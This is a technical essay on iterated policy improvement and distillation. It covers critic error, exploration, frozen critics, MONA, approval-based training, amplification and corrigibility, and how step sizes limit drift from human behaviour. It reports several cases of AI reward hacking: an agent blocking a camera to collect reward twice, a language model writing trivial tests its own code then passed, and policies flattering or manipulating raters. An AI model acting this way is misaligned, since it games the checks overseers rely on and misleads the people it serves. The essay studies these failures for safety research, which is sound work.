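With a greedy step, h is infinite and the last term vanishes, which leaves γᵏ, the rate of ordinary policy iteration. A large enough finite h makes the last term as small as one likes, so soft steps can match that rate. Johnson and colleagues also show that no choice of step sizes can do much better in the early rounds. They construct problems with 2n + 1 situations. In these problems, at least half of γᵏ times the initial gap remains for every k below n.

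Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, show that, with any constant step size, the policies themselves converge to one optimal policy, even when there are several. This is stronger than convergence of the value, which can occur while the policy keeps moving among equally good options. Near the end, the error of the soft step shrinks roughly as exp(−h · Δ · k), where Δ is the smallest gap in optimal value between a best action and a suboptimal one. The three-action example has the same exponential. Their theorem also covers other ways of penalizing a step's distance from the previous iterate, which change how the loop approaches the optimum but not whether it gets there. With squared Euclidean distance, for instance, the loop reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds and stays there.

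The critic doesn't have to evaluate each new policy fully. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2025) analyses a version that updates the previous round's value estimates by looking only one decision ahead. The estimates therefore lag behind the policy throughout, but the gap to the optimum still shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

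### Errors in the critic

All these theorems assume that the critic's update is computed exactly and that the new policy can take any form. Real loops often stall well before the optimum, but whatever stalls them is a safeguard only if it limits how far the policy moves from the human, by an amount that engineers can set or at least know beforehand.

Critic error has the best-known theory. Suppose that in every round the estimated values are wrong by at most ε in any situation, and that the improvement step is greedy. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state the classical bound for this approximate policy iteration. In the long run,

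optimal value − value of πk ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)².

The multiplier on ε is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. The bound allows a loss of 198 for an error of 0.01, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

The formula cannot be improved in general. Scherrer and Lesner describe a row of numbered positions. From each one the policy can move a place down for free or stay and pay a penalty, and the best plan is always to move. The estimates start out exactly right. In each round the critic then errs by ε at just two positions, which shift one place along the row every time. That is enough for each round to produce a policy that stays forever at one position, a different one in every round, and the loss there approaches the bound. (They work this through for value iteration, and the same example attains the bound for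 policy iteration.)

The bound measures the policy's distance from the optimum, not from the human. With a small ε, it places the policy near the best achievable reward, which may be far from anything the human does. With a large ε, the policy can end up almost anywhere, including at the actions the critic overrates. Critic error can keep a loop from the true optimum, but it does so by sending the loop toward a false one. In the three-action case, the critic overrates the exploit by 12, and that error draws the policy there.

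The outcome depends partly on whether the errors are random or systematic. Lazić and colleagues note that greedy approximate policy iteration often oscillates in practice and isn't guaranteed to converge. Soft steps are steadier because they add up the estimated advantages from all rounds. Suppose one action is better than another by 1, and each round's estimate of that difference has an independent random error of about 3. After 100 rounds, the true differences add up to 100, but the random errors add up to only about 30.

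Lazić and colleagues tested this on a choice between two options with noisy payoffs. In each of 100 rounds, the program tried the options 20 times and then updated its policy. Soft steps found the better option in every setting. TRPO, a popular algorithm that goes as far as it can each round within a cap on KL divergence, found the better option quickly but kept switching away whenever a noisy estimate favored the other one. Random noise therefore does little to stop soft steps, but a systematic error adds up over the rounds as reliably as a real advantage does.

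### Imperfect copies

Distillation loses something in each round, but the simplest kind of loss only slows the loop. Suppose each copy captures half of the intended change in log probabilities. Every step of size h then acts like a step of size h/2, and the exploit reaches 97% in round 16 instead of round 8.

A network that cannot represent the improved policy is a more lasting obstacle. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (Alfano and Rebeschini, 2022) studies policies built from a fixed list of features. When those features can describe the action values only approximately, the loop still converges at a geometric rate, but only up to an error that depends on how well the features fit the action values and how accurately those values are estimated. This error does limit improvement, but where the limit falls depends on the features. They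 might rule out the exploit, or they might rule out the good action and leave the exploit available.

Smaller steps make copying easier. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) treats the improved policy as a moving target for the trained network. A small step moves the target slowly, so the network can keep up. But smaller steps also slow progress, because one term of the error bound is one divided by the cumulative step size (the step size times the number of rounds).

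Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, finds a similar trade-off when each greedy step is only approximately greedy. Conservative policy iteration mixes a small share of the new policy into the old one each round. Its performance guarantee can be arbitrarily better than that of taking full steps, but the number of rounds may grow as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), where ε is the shortfall of each greedy step. Given enough rounds, small steps can therefore get closer to the critic's optimum than full steps would.

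### Local optima and actions nobody tried

A loop can also get stuck. Lazić and colleagues cite a proof that, even for simple policies built from linear features, the quantity that a TRPO-style step maximizes can have flat stretches and, in the worst case, exponentially many local optima. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, as measured by the critic's scores. Nothing keeps that policy close to the human's. Adding a KL penalty makes local optima and flat stretches less of a problem.

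Lack of exploration is the more common problem. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built a test with 100 actions. Half of them gave no reward, half gave about 0.5, and one gave 1 on average. They ran PPO, a widely used algorithm that stops raising an action's probability in a given round once it has grown by a set percentage. In about half of the runs, PPO never settled on the best action. It kept raising the probability of the mediocre actions it had sampled, which made the best one less likely to appear in the next sample. It still failed in 15% of runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller. A version that penalized KL divergence from the previous iterate, as the soft step does, succeeded in all 20 runs.

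Long plans make exploration harder still. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of situations with a reward only at the far end, and a policy that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at each link. Plain gradient methods adjust a policy in proportion to how much a small change would help. On a chain of length H, that benefit is at most (1/3) to the power H/4, which is less than 10⁻⁷¹ for H = 600, so the policy barely changes. The paper adds that algorithms designed for exploration can solve the same chain with a manageable amount of data.

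Of all the obstacles, limited exploration comes closest to being a safeguard. Exploits are often rare in human behaviour, and a loop that never samples an action cannot reinforce it. In the three-action case, the exploit has a probability of 0.63% after the first step. If engineers distil that policy from 100 sampled actions, the sample has a 53% chance of containing no exploit. A copy that matched such a sample exactly would lose the exploit permanently.

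With 1,000 samples, the chance falls to 0.2%. The protection weakens as engineers draw more samples, and they have good reason to do so, because drawing too few would also lose rare good actions. Losing rare actions also doesn't stop the loop from optimizing over the actions that remain. Wu and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, giving the models at least a thousand attempts on most questions. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. It therefore solved fewer questions overall, though it was more accurate on a single attempt.

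## Does the outcome depend on what the critic is?

A loop settles when it reaches a fixed point, a policy that another round of improvement and distillation would leave unchanged. Policy iteration settles on a policy that maximizes reward over the whole task, but only because engineers refit the critic after every round. If they don't, the loop may settle on a different policy, which need not maximize any reward.

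### A critic that stays with the human

Suppose engineers fit a critic once, to what happens when the human carries on, and reuse it in every later round. The greedy step picks the action a with the highest value Q0(s, a) in each situation s. A second greedy step uses the same values and picks the same actions, so the policy stops changing after one round.

Soft steps lead to the same policy more slowly, as they did with the frozen score in the three-action example. Over many rounds, the policy approaches the one-step optimum, which takes the best action in each situation, assuming the human makes every later decision.

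This is still optimization, and it can carry the policy a long way from the human at any single decision. No later round corrects the critic's mistakes either, so the support clerk would still end up promising a delivery date to everyone. But a frozen critic gives the policy little reason to start a long plan that the human would rarely finish. Suppose the policy can either take a safe reward of 1 or begin a plan of m steps that pays R at the end and nothing if abandoned. If the human, having begun, takes each remaining step with probability p, the frozen critic values beginning the plan at

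pᵐ⁻¹ · R.

The greedy policy begins the plan only if this value is more than 1. In the A-B-C task, m is 3 and p is 0.1, so R would have to exceed 100, but it was only 10. A fourth step would raise the threshold to 1,000. If engineers refit the critic every round, any R above 1 is enough. The formula is the same whether the plan is a clever solution that people would welcome or an exploit that takes several steps to set up.

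The protection is incomplete because the improved policy acts at every decision and its improvements can combine. If someone starts the A-B-C policy at B, it moves on and collects the 10, although the critic valued moving on at only 1. A frozen critic discourages the policy from setting up a long exploit, but doesn't stop it from finishing one already under way.

### Each re-evaluation adds foresight

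Each greedy round with a refitted exact critic adds at least one decision of foresight. By the policy improvement theorem, π1 is worth at least as much as making the best single decision before the human takes over. π2 is worth at least as much as making the best decision and then following π1, and therefore at least as much as making the best two decisions before the human takes over. After k rounds, the policy does at least as well as making the best k decisions before the human takes over. It can do much better, since the A-B-C policy needed only two rounds for a plan of any length.

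In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind directly varied the foresight of an agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box entering the hole, so the intended behaviour is to deliver one box. But the agent can first block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

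The researchers computed the values of a policy that does the task as intended and used them to score everything beyond the agent's optimization horizon, the number of steps whose actual rewards count in training. This is the frozen critic with adjustable lookahead. With a horizon of one step, the agent delivered a single box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. If the intended policy would deliver one box whether or not the camera is blocked, a detour to block it incurs a penalty of 0.01 per step and gains nothing. Only an agent whose training counts the reward for a second delivery therefore has a reason to make the detour.

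The researchers also added noise to the values. Agents then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which they did it well without tampering with the camera.

In this toy world, the researchers already knew which policy was honest and could compute its values, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but not how often real systems would need it. A shorter horizon is also not always the more restrained choice. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to get the maximum return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly take the first steps of a long exploit by accident, if those steps earned high reward by themselves.

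### A person's approval as the critic

Outside a small grid, nobody can compute the exact value of a human's continuation. Engineers can ask a person instead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its policy chooses, in each situation, the action with the highest

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, and approval is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Instead of approval, ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards the policy actually collects later. MONA's training doesn't use these later rewards, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

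The amount of optimization depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of an expert's continuation, the result is exactly one policy improvement step over the expert, which is the one-step optimum of the frozen critic. If approval equals the value of an optimal policy's continuation, the result is an optimal policy. Real approval is an opinion rather than either of these values, so the loop settles on the actions that people rate most highly, including any they rate highly by mistake.

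The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has based much of a research programme on approval of this kind. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, describes the target as roughly the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give an action if they had just seen it. The argument for this target is that the worst errors should be easy to avoid, because even though human values are complicated, a model needs only a rough idea of people to predict that they would strongly disapprove of an attempt to kill or manipulate them.

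Smaller errors are harder to rule out. Raters may prefer an answer that flatters them to one that is true. MONA removes the incentive for exploits in which an early action leads to reward only through a later one, but Farquhar and colleagues state that it does nothing about flattery, which takes only one step. The exploit in the three-action example also took only one step.

The same ratings can also produce very different loops. If the loop maximizes the rating of each action separately, it ends at the best-rated action in each situation. If it maximizes the sum of all future ratings, approval becomes an ordinary reward and the loop is policy iteration again. The policy would then raise its total by bringing about situations in which high ratings come easily, or by making the rater more gullible so that later ratings are higher.

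The timing of the judgment matters too. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, discusses a distinction that the researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. If a system maximizes the evaluation that a person eventually gives, brainwashing that person is a good plan. If the person judges the plan beforehand, as they are now, brainwashing them gets a low score. Byrnes sees two practical difficulties with judging plans beforehand. A capable system would consider billions of plans, so a learned model would have to stand in for the person, and its judgments might differ from theirs. The person also can't judge ideas that they don't understand.

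Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to construct approval. In the most cautious, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve of actions that would help them do so. Overseers can instead judge how useful an action is by assuming the agent will continue the task, without observing what it does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than carrying one out. This method makes approval a partly re-evaluated critic, because overseers who know that the agent has improved will approve of more ambitious actions, though those actions still have to make sense to them. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and rates the first action by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

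In the experiments on MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), multi-step reward hacking returned when approval was computed from the outcomes of rollouts. Frozen critics could have a similar problem, because a single action can score well by influencing whoever takes over afterwards.

They also tried MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but deliberately ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same grades but trained each of the two steps only on its own grade. It earned less measured reward, and its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. (The model was already good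 at such problems, so the researchers had to instruct it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They suspect this affected the training in subtle ways.)

The drawback of approval is that overseers don't reward good ideas they can't follow. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players until after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move.

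### A person working with copies of the model

Another kind of loop has no critic. In Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, the improved behaviour comes from a person working with several copies of the current model. In the amplification step, the person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The distillation step trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person works with copies of that model in the next round.

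*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the procedure on five small computational tasks. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where a given item ends up after up to 64 moves. A 64-move question can be split into two: where the item is after 32 moves, and where another 32 moves lead from there. A hand-written program took the person's place, and a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so that the program had to do less.

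The main model, which had no external reward or answer key, learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. The experiment shows that a loop without a reward can be stable and learn something. It provides no evidence about people, because the splits came from a program that was correct by design, and a person might split a question incorrectly.

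To see where such a loop settles, let H[M] be the behaviour of a person who can put questions to a model M. If distillation is perfect,

Mk+1 = H[Mk],

and the loop stops changing at a model for which M = H[M]. This model answers every question as the person would if the person could consult that same model. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH*, a person named Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* arrives at the same object by letting a person delegate questions to further copies of that person, up to a total of n calls, and then removing the limit on n.

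If the first model is useless, M1 is a person alone and M2 is a person helped by people working alone. With two subquestions per question, Mk does the work of 2ᵏ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. The first model soon stops affecting the answers. For example, a question that takes five levels of splitting gets the same answer from round six onwards, whatever the first model was like. Reaching HCH would take infinitely many rounds, so a real system can only approximate it.

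The equation contains no reward. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano makes this the main point of a comparison with DeepMind's program. A reinforcement learner needs a reward function, and it isn't clear how to write one that captures what people care about. Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero as starting from a way of improving a policy (tree search) and converging toward a fixed point of that improvement. Christiano proposes keeping this loop but replacing tree search with an improvement that preserves alignment, by which Christiano means that the model is trying to help the person it works for.

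The argument is an induction over rounds. Suppose the current model is aligned. A person and their aligned assistants are together still trying to do what the person wants, so the team is aligned too. If distillation copies the team faithfully, the next model is also aligned, and so on for every later round. Christiano accepts that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would make the induction fail, but thinks that giving an aligned model longer to think might not.

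The comparison is weak in one respect, because tree search in Go includes a reward. The rules decide who won, so AlphaGo Zero's fixed point is also the policy that wins most often. A commenter on Christiano's post adds that the outcome of each game ties the program to reality. Even a game full of bad moves ends with a winner, whereas a team of people and models gets no comparable signal when it answers a question badly.

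Optimization can also happen without a reward. If the people in the tree list a thousand advertisements and keep the one with the most predicted clicks, they are optimizing for clicks. The FAQ gives an example in which every member means well. An operator wants YouTube to earn more, and one group of agents suggests increasing views to achieve this. Another group, which doesn't know the original goal, then raises the view count by counting every view three times. Whether HCH is safe therefore depends on how the person divides up work and which methods they are willing to use.

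### Do small errors compound?

The induction also has to hold in every round. If each round independently has a 1% chance of losing some important property, the chance of keeping it through 100 rounds is only about 37%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that the induction can even begin. He argues that training a model toward some behaviour produces a model that mostly behaves that way, with odd exceptions on unusual inputs, which powerful optimization tends to generate. He adds that once a flawed model helps to train its successor, engineers can no longer treat the training process as neutral. The FAQ raises a simpler version of this worry about Christiano's plan, which is that a loss of detail that is tolerable in one round might not be tolerable after 100.

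Christiano has two replies. The first is that imitation is only part of distillation. According to the FAQ, imitation mostly gives the new model a starting point, and most of the assurance comes from training it on approval and searching for inputs on which it fails. Because the amplified team is stronger than the model it is training, it can audit a random sample of that model's actions in depth and harshly penalize any attempt to subvert its operators.

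This reply changes the kind of loop. A model that only imitates the team has nothing further to learn once it matches the team. If it also learns from rewards, it moves toward whatever the team rates most highly, so the team's approval becomes a critic. A team that can spend hours on one action is harder to fool than a single rater, but the loop will still find any mistakes the team makes consistently. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications will involve learning a reward function from the amplified team and training the model to maximize it, so this is likely to be the usual form of the procedure.

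The second reply is that errors need not accumulate if the models help to correct them. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses its title word to mean a broad willingness to be corrected, keep people informed and leave them in control. A model with a slightly wrong idea of its operator's preferences can still recognize that the operator would want the error fixed, so it would help to build a successor with a smaller error. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that models that start anywhere near acceptable behaviour tend to move closer to it.

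A simple formula captures the disagreement. Let dk be the size of the error after k rounds, let each round add a new error e, and let c be the share of the old error that carries over:

dk+1 = c · dk + e.

With e = 1 and c = 1, the errors add up to 100 after 100 rounds. With c = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10, while with c = 1.05 it passes 2,600 by round 100. Christiano's argument implies that c is below 1 as long as the model remains corrigible. The worry about compounding is that c is 1 or more, or that one round will introduce an error so large that the model stops cooperating with correction.

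Christiano concedes part of this. In the post, he describes his argument as "not at all formal" and grants that learned corrigibility can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs, so it is no defence against that kind of failure. His *Prize for probable problems* lists obstacles that might defeat the whole approach, including errors that amplification makes larger and that engineers cannot easily control. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) rejects the picture of a basin altogether. Byrnes objects instead that amplification would never produce a very capable system.

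The toy experiments don't determine the value of c, because they had no operator whose preferences a model could get wrong. An informative test would run many rounds with real people, plant a known error in an early model, and measure whether the error shrinks.

### What each loop holds fixed

| Loop | What stays the same in every round | Where the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| Critic frozen on the human | The value of the human's continuation | The best action in each situation if the human took over afterwards |
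| Critic refitted every round | The reward | The highest total reward over the whole task |
| Approval of each action | The person's judgment | The highest-rated action in each situation |
| Amplification, distilled by imitation | The person who splits questions and combines answers | HCH |

Not every "improve, then distill" loop therefore becomes long-horizon optimization. A loop does when engineers refit the critic to each new policy and the reward covers the whole task. The other three loops use human input every round: a record of how the person would continue, the person's opinion, or the person's way of working. That input limits which plans the loop can find, and how well it does so depends on the quality of the input.

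None of the four loops directly limits how far the policy moves from π0. A frozen critic can make a one-in-a-million action certain by scoring it highest, which is a move of 13.8 nats at a single decision. Raters may give their highest marks to something they would never do themselves. After ten rounds of amplification, the model's answers may have little in common with what one person would say alone.

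## Is it enough to cap the rounds or shrink the steps?

Engineers can try to limit the loop from outside, by stopping after a few rounds or by making each step smaller than the last. When the critic's scores stay the same throughout, both safeguards control a single number, the cumulative step size S. The earlier formula for repeated soft steps still holds if each round i has its own step size hi:

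πk(a) = π0(a) · exp(S · A(a)) / Z, where S = h1 + h2 + … + hk.

A single soft step of size S from the human produces the same policy, so all k rounds together amount to maximizing, once,

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where β = 1/S sets the penalty for leaving the human. Three rounds of size 1, each with a penalty only for leaving the previous iterate, end exactly where a single step from the human with β = 1/3 ends.

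A limit on S therefore limits how far the policy can move from the human. If the highest and lowest scores differ by w, no action can become more than exp(S · w) times as likely as it was for the human, so the KL divergence from the human is at most S · w. When S is small, a tighter limit applies. The divergence grows with S at a rate of S times the variance of the scores under the current policy, and that variance is at most w²/4. Integrating over S gives a limit of S²w²/8. For the support clerk, whose scores span 0.2, S = 10 allows at most 0.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.12.

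### How quickly rounds add up

An engineer who compares each policy only with the one before can badly underestimate its distance from the human, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two bell curves of the same width, with centres d widths apart, have a divergence of d²/2 nats, so a shift of 0.14 widths produces a divergence of about 0.01 nats. A fixed critic shifts the policy in the same direction every time. Ten such shifts add up to 1.4 widths, which is a divergence of about 1 nat, ten times the sum of the separate divergences. Ten shifts in unrelated directions would average about 0.1 nats.

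The square is only a rough guide. One soft step with h = 1 moves the clerk 0.0006 nats, and ten such steps move the clerk 0.12 nats, about 200 times as far. The distance grows faster than the square here because rare, high-scoring replies become more common, which raises the variance of the scores.

Larger steps compound in their own ways:

| Rounds | Best-of-4 each time equals | KL limit (nats) | Top 10% each time equals | Limit on expected cost | Aligned steps of 0.01 nats |
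|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | top 10% | 10 × human | 0.01 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.8 | top 1% | 100 × | 0.04 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.2 | top 0.1% | 1,000 × | 0.09 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 5.9 | top 0.001% | 100,000 × | 0.25 |
| 10 | best-of-1,048,576 | 12.9 | one in 10 billion | 10 billion × | about 1 |

The best-of-4 columns assume that distillation copies each policy exactly and that the critic ranks outputs the same way in every round, without ties. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that applying best-of-n k times is equivalent to applying best-of-nᵏ once to the starting policy. The KL limits come from a formula by Beirami and colleagues, who show that it exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. For n = 1,024 and outputs no likelier than one in a billion, the difference is at most about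 0.002 nats. Page-long answers are usually far less likely than that, so a language model would move nearly the full 5.9 nats in five rounds.

Sessa and colleagues also connect best-of-n to the penalized problem. When each output is improbable, best-of-n is a soft step whose score is log F(a), where F(a) is the chance that a random draw from the starting policy does no better than a. Its penalty is β = 1/(n − 1), so S = n − 1. Best-of-4 has S = 3, and repeating it raises S to 15, 63, 255 and 1,023. Although the procedure is the same each round, each step is four times as large as the last on this fixed scale. The divergence rises by only about log 4, or 1.4 nats, per round, because the selected outputs soon all rank near the top and their scores differ very little.

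One experiment tested repetition on a model that summarizes news articles. With a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 distillation, the reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest n. With repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4, which replaced the reference policy every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising and the model kept moving away from its starting policy. At any given distance from that policy, repeated and single-round training reached about the same reward. In this experiment, then, repetition removed the point at which training would have levelled off, without leading to a different kind of policy.

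That levelling-off is a real limit, and engineers have a reason to get past it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the original policy, and further improvement takes more rounds.

Carey's guarantee for quantilizers with hidden effects that may include benefits loosens as fast as the cost limit in the table. Its worst case goes from −10k − 9c after one round to −100k − 99c after two, where k here limits the average hidden harm of the human's actions and c is the largest hidden benefit. An engineer who wants to allow ten rounds and keep expected cost within 100 times the human's must keep the top 63% of actions in each round, since 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01.

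Capping the rounds alone isn't enough, because the increase in a plan's probability also compounds across the decisions within a round. After a single round, an agent that takes a top-10% action at each of ten decisions may follow a particular ten-step plan up to 10 billion times as often as the human would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

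### Why capping greedy rounds hardly binds

A greedy step has no finite size, so capping the number of greedy rounds can't limit S. Policy iteration also usually reaches the optimum in few rounds, so a cap is unlikely to help by stopping it early.

Theorists have proved limits on the number of rounds. Let n be the number of situations, m the total number of actions counted over all situations, and γ the discount factor. In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that, for a fixed discount, the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however precise the answer must be. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, tightened the limit to

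(m − n) · log(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) rounds,

after rounding the fraction up to a whole number. The argument relies on the fact that each greedy round shrinks the largest gap to the optimal value by at least a factor of γ. For γ = 0.9, 24 rounds shrink the gap to less than a tenth. By then, at least one bad action in the earlier policy can never return, because any policy that used it would have a larger gap than that. There are m − n surplus actions to eliminate. With 50 situations and 50 actions in each, the limit is 58,800 rounds, compared with about 12 million under Ye's original formula.

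Even 58,800 rounds is far more than the handful usual in practice. Scherrer notes that on random problems the number of rounds often grows more slowly than the number of situations.

Newton's method helps explain the speed. It finds where a curve crosses zero by replacing the curve with its tangent at the current guess, jumping to where the tangent crosses zero, and repeating. The optimal values solve the Bellman equation, in which the value of each situation equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Maximizing over actions puts kinks in this equation, but fixing the greedy policy removes them and leaves a set of linear equations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes these linear equations as a flat surface that touches the original curve at the current values. Evaluating the new policy solves them exactly, which is the same step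 as jumping to where the tangent crosses zero.

A made-up task with one situation shows the effect. The first action pays 1 and ends the task half the time. The second pays 0.5 and ends it a tenth of the time. The value must satisfy

V = max(1 + 0.5 · V, 0.5 + 0.9 · V).

A policy that always takes the first action is worth 2. Taking the second action once and then following that policy is worth 2.3. Policy iteration therefore switches to the second action, solves V = 0.5 + 0.9 · V, and gets 5, the optimum. The gain is 3 rather than 0.3 because the new policy takes the second action every time. Value iteration moves from 2 to 2.3, then to 2.57, and reaches only 3.95 after ten passes.

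Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)*, prove that policy iteration is exactly Newton's method adapted to functions with kinks. Near the solution it converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles per round. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) reports a further conclusion by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, that one round from a well-chosen start can already come close to the optimum. A competent human may well be such a start, although the same paper says there is no general rule for recognizing a good start. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) adds that the conditions of classical Newton theory are hard to check on decision problems, and describes Ye's result and its refinements as the most meaningful analysis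 of the convergence rate.

There are exceptions. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct problems with no randomness and at most two actions per situation, where the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of situations. The successive policies act as a binary counter that goes up by one at a time. A cap of three rounds would stop the loop very early on such a problem. But the construction needs carefully arranged rewards and a discount factor that gets extremely close to 1 as the problem grows, and an engineer has no reason to expect either in an ordinary task.

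In the A-B-C task, two greedy rounds were enough for a plan of any length, so only a cap of one round would have prevented this. But even one greedy round can make a one-in-a-million action certain.

### Steps that shrink

Shrinking the steps bounds the policy only if the steps have a finite sum.

| Step size in round k | S after 10 rounds | S after 100 rounds | Final limit on S |
|---|---|---|---|
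| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1/k² | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| 1/k | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| 1/√k | 5.0 | 18.6 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |

With steps of 1/k, S passes 5 in round 83 and 10 in round 12,367, even though the hundredth step is only a hundredth of the first. Under this schedule, the exploit in the earlier example overtakes the good action in round 56 instead of round five. If each step is half the previous one, the exploit's share never exceeds 0.63%.

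Schedules like 1/k are common in optimization because their sum is infinite. The steps become small enough to average out noise, but together they can cover any distance, so the starting point doesn't limit where the algorithm ends. An engineer who borrows a standard decaying schedule will probably slow the loop without limiting how far it can go.

Halving the step size each round bounds the loop by making the later rounds almost irrelevant. After ten rounds S is 0.999, and a million more would add less than 0.001. The procedure is then a roundabout way of taking one step from the human with β = 1.

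This equivalence breaks down if engineers refit the critic after every round. In the A-B-C task, a single soft step of size 1 raises the chance of completing the long plan from 0.5% to 6.7%. Halving steps also have a total size of 1, but with a refitted critic they raise it to about 76%:

| | Go on at A | Move on at B | Collect at C | Complete the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
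| One step of size 1 | 29% | 23% | 99.96% | 6.7% |
| Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … with refitting | 80% | 96% | 99.96% | 76% |

The first half-step makes the policy much more likely to collect at C. This raises the value of moving on at B and, in later rounds, at A. So as the steps shrink, the advantages they multiply grow.

The limit of S · w per decision still holds if w is the largest spread of the critic's scores in any round. But w can be large when the scores are values that add up rewards over a whole task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values can span 100, so S = 1 allows up to 100 nats at a single decision. S therefore gives a useful limit only if engineers also know or control the scale of the critic's scores.

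### Mixing in the new policy a little at a time

Conservative policy iteration shrinks the greedy step in a different way. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for cases where the critic is only approximately right. Each round mixes in a share α of a nearly greedy policy π′:

πk+1 = (1 − α) · πk + α · π′.

With mixing rates α1, α2, …, αk, the weight that the original human policy keeps after k rounds is

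weight = (1 − α1) · (1 − α2) · … · (1 − αk).

Since 1 − α is never more than exp(−α), the human's weight after k rounds is at most exp(−(α1 + … + αk)). The weight therefore goes to zero if the rates have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite and every rate is below 1, the weight converges to a positive limit. With a constant rate of 0.1, the human's weight is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is exactly 1/(k + 1), which also goes to zero. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it converges to about 29%.

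Keeping 29% is a weaker protection than it sounds. It guarantees that the policy takes each of the human's actions at least 29% as often as the human does, but it doesn't limit how much more often the policy can take an action than the human would. The other 71% could all go to an action that the human takes one time in a million. The policy also draws from the mixture again at every decision, so the chance that the human's part makes all of ten decisions is about four in a million.

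Kakade and Langford's algorithm chooses α so that performance rises. It first estimates G, the average advantage of the new policy's choices in the situations that the current policy visits. Mixing in a share α gains an amount proportional to α. It also changes which situations the policy visits, so G becomes less accurate as a guide, and the possible loss from this grows with α². If rewards lie between 0 and R, and values are rescaled to the same range, the choice

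α = (1 − γ) · G / (4R)

guarantees a gain of at least G²/(8R). In practice the algorithm subtracts a margin from its estimate of G to allow for error.

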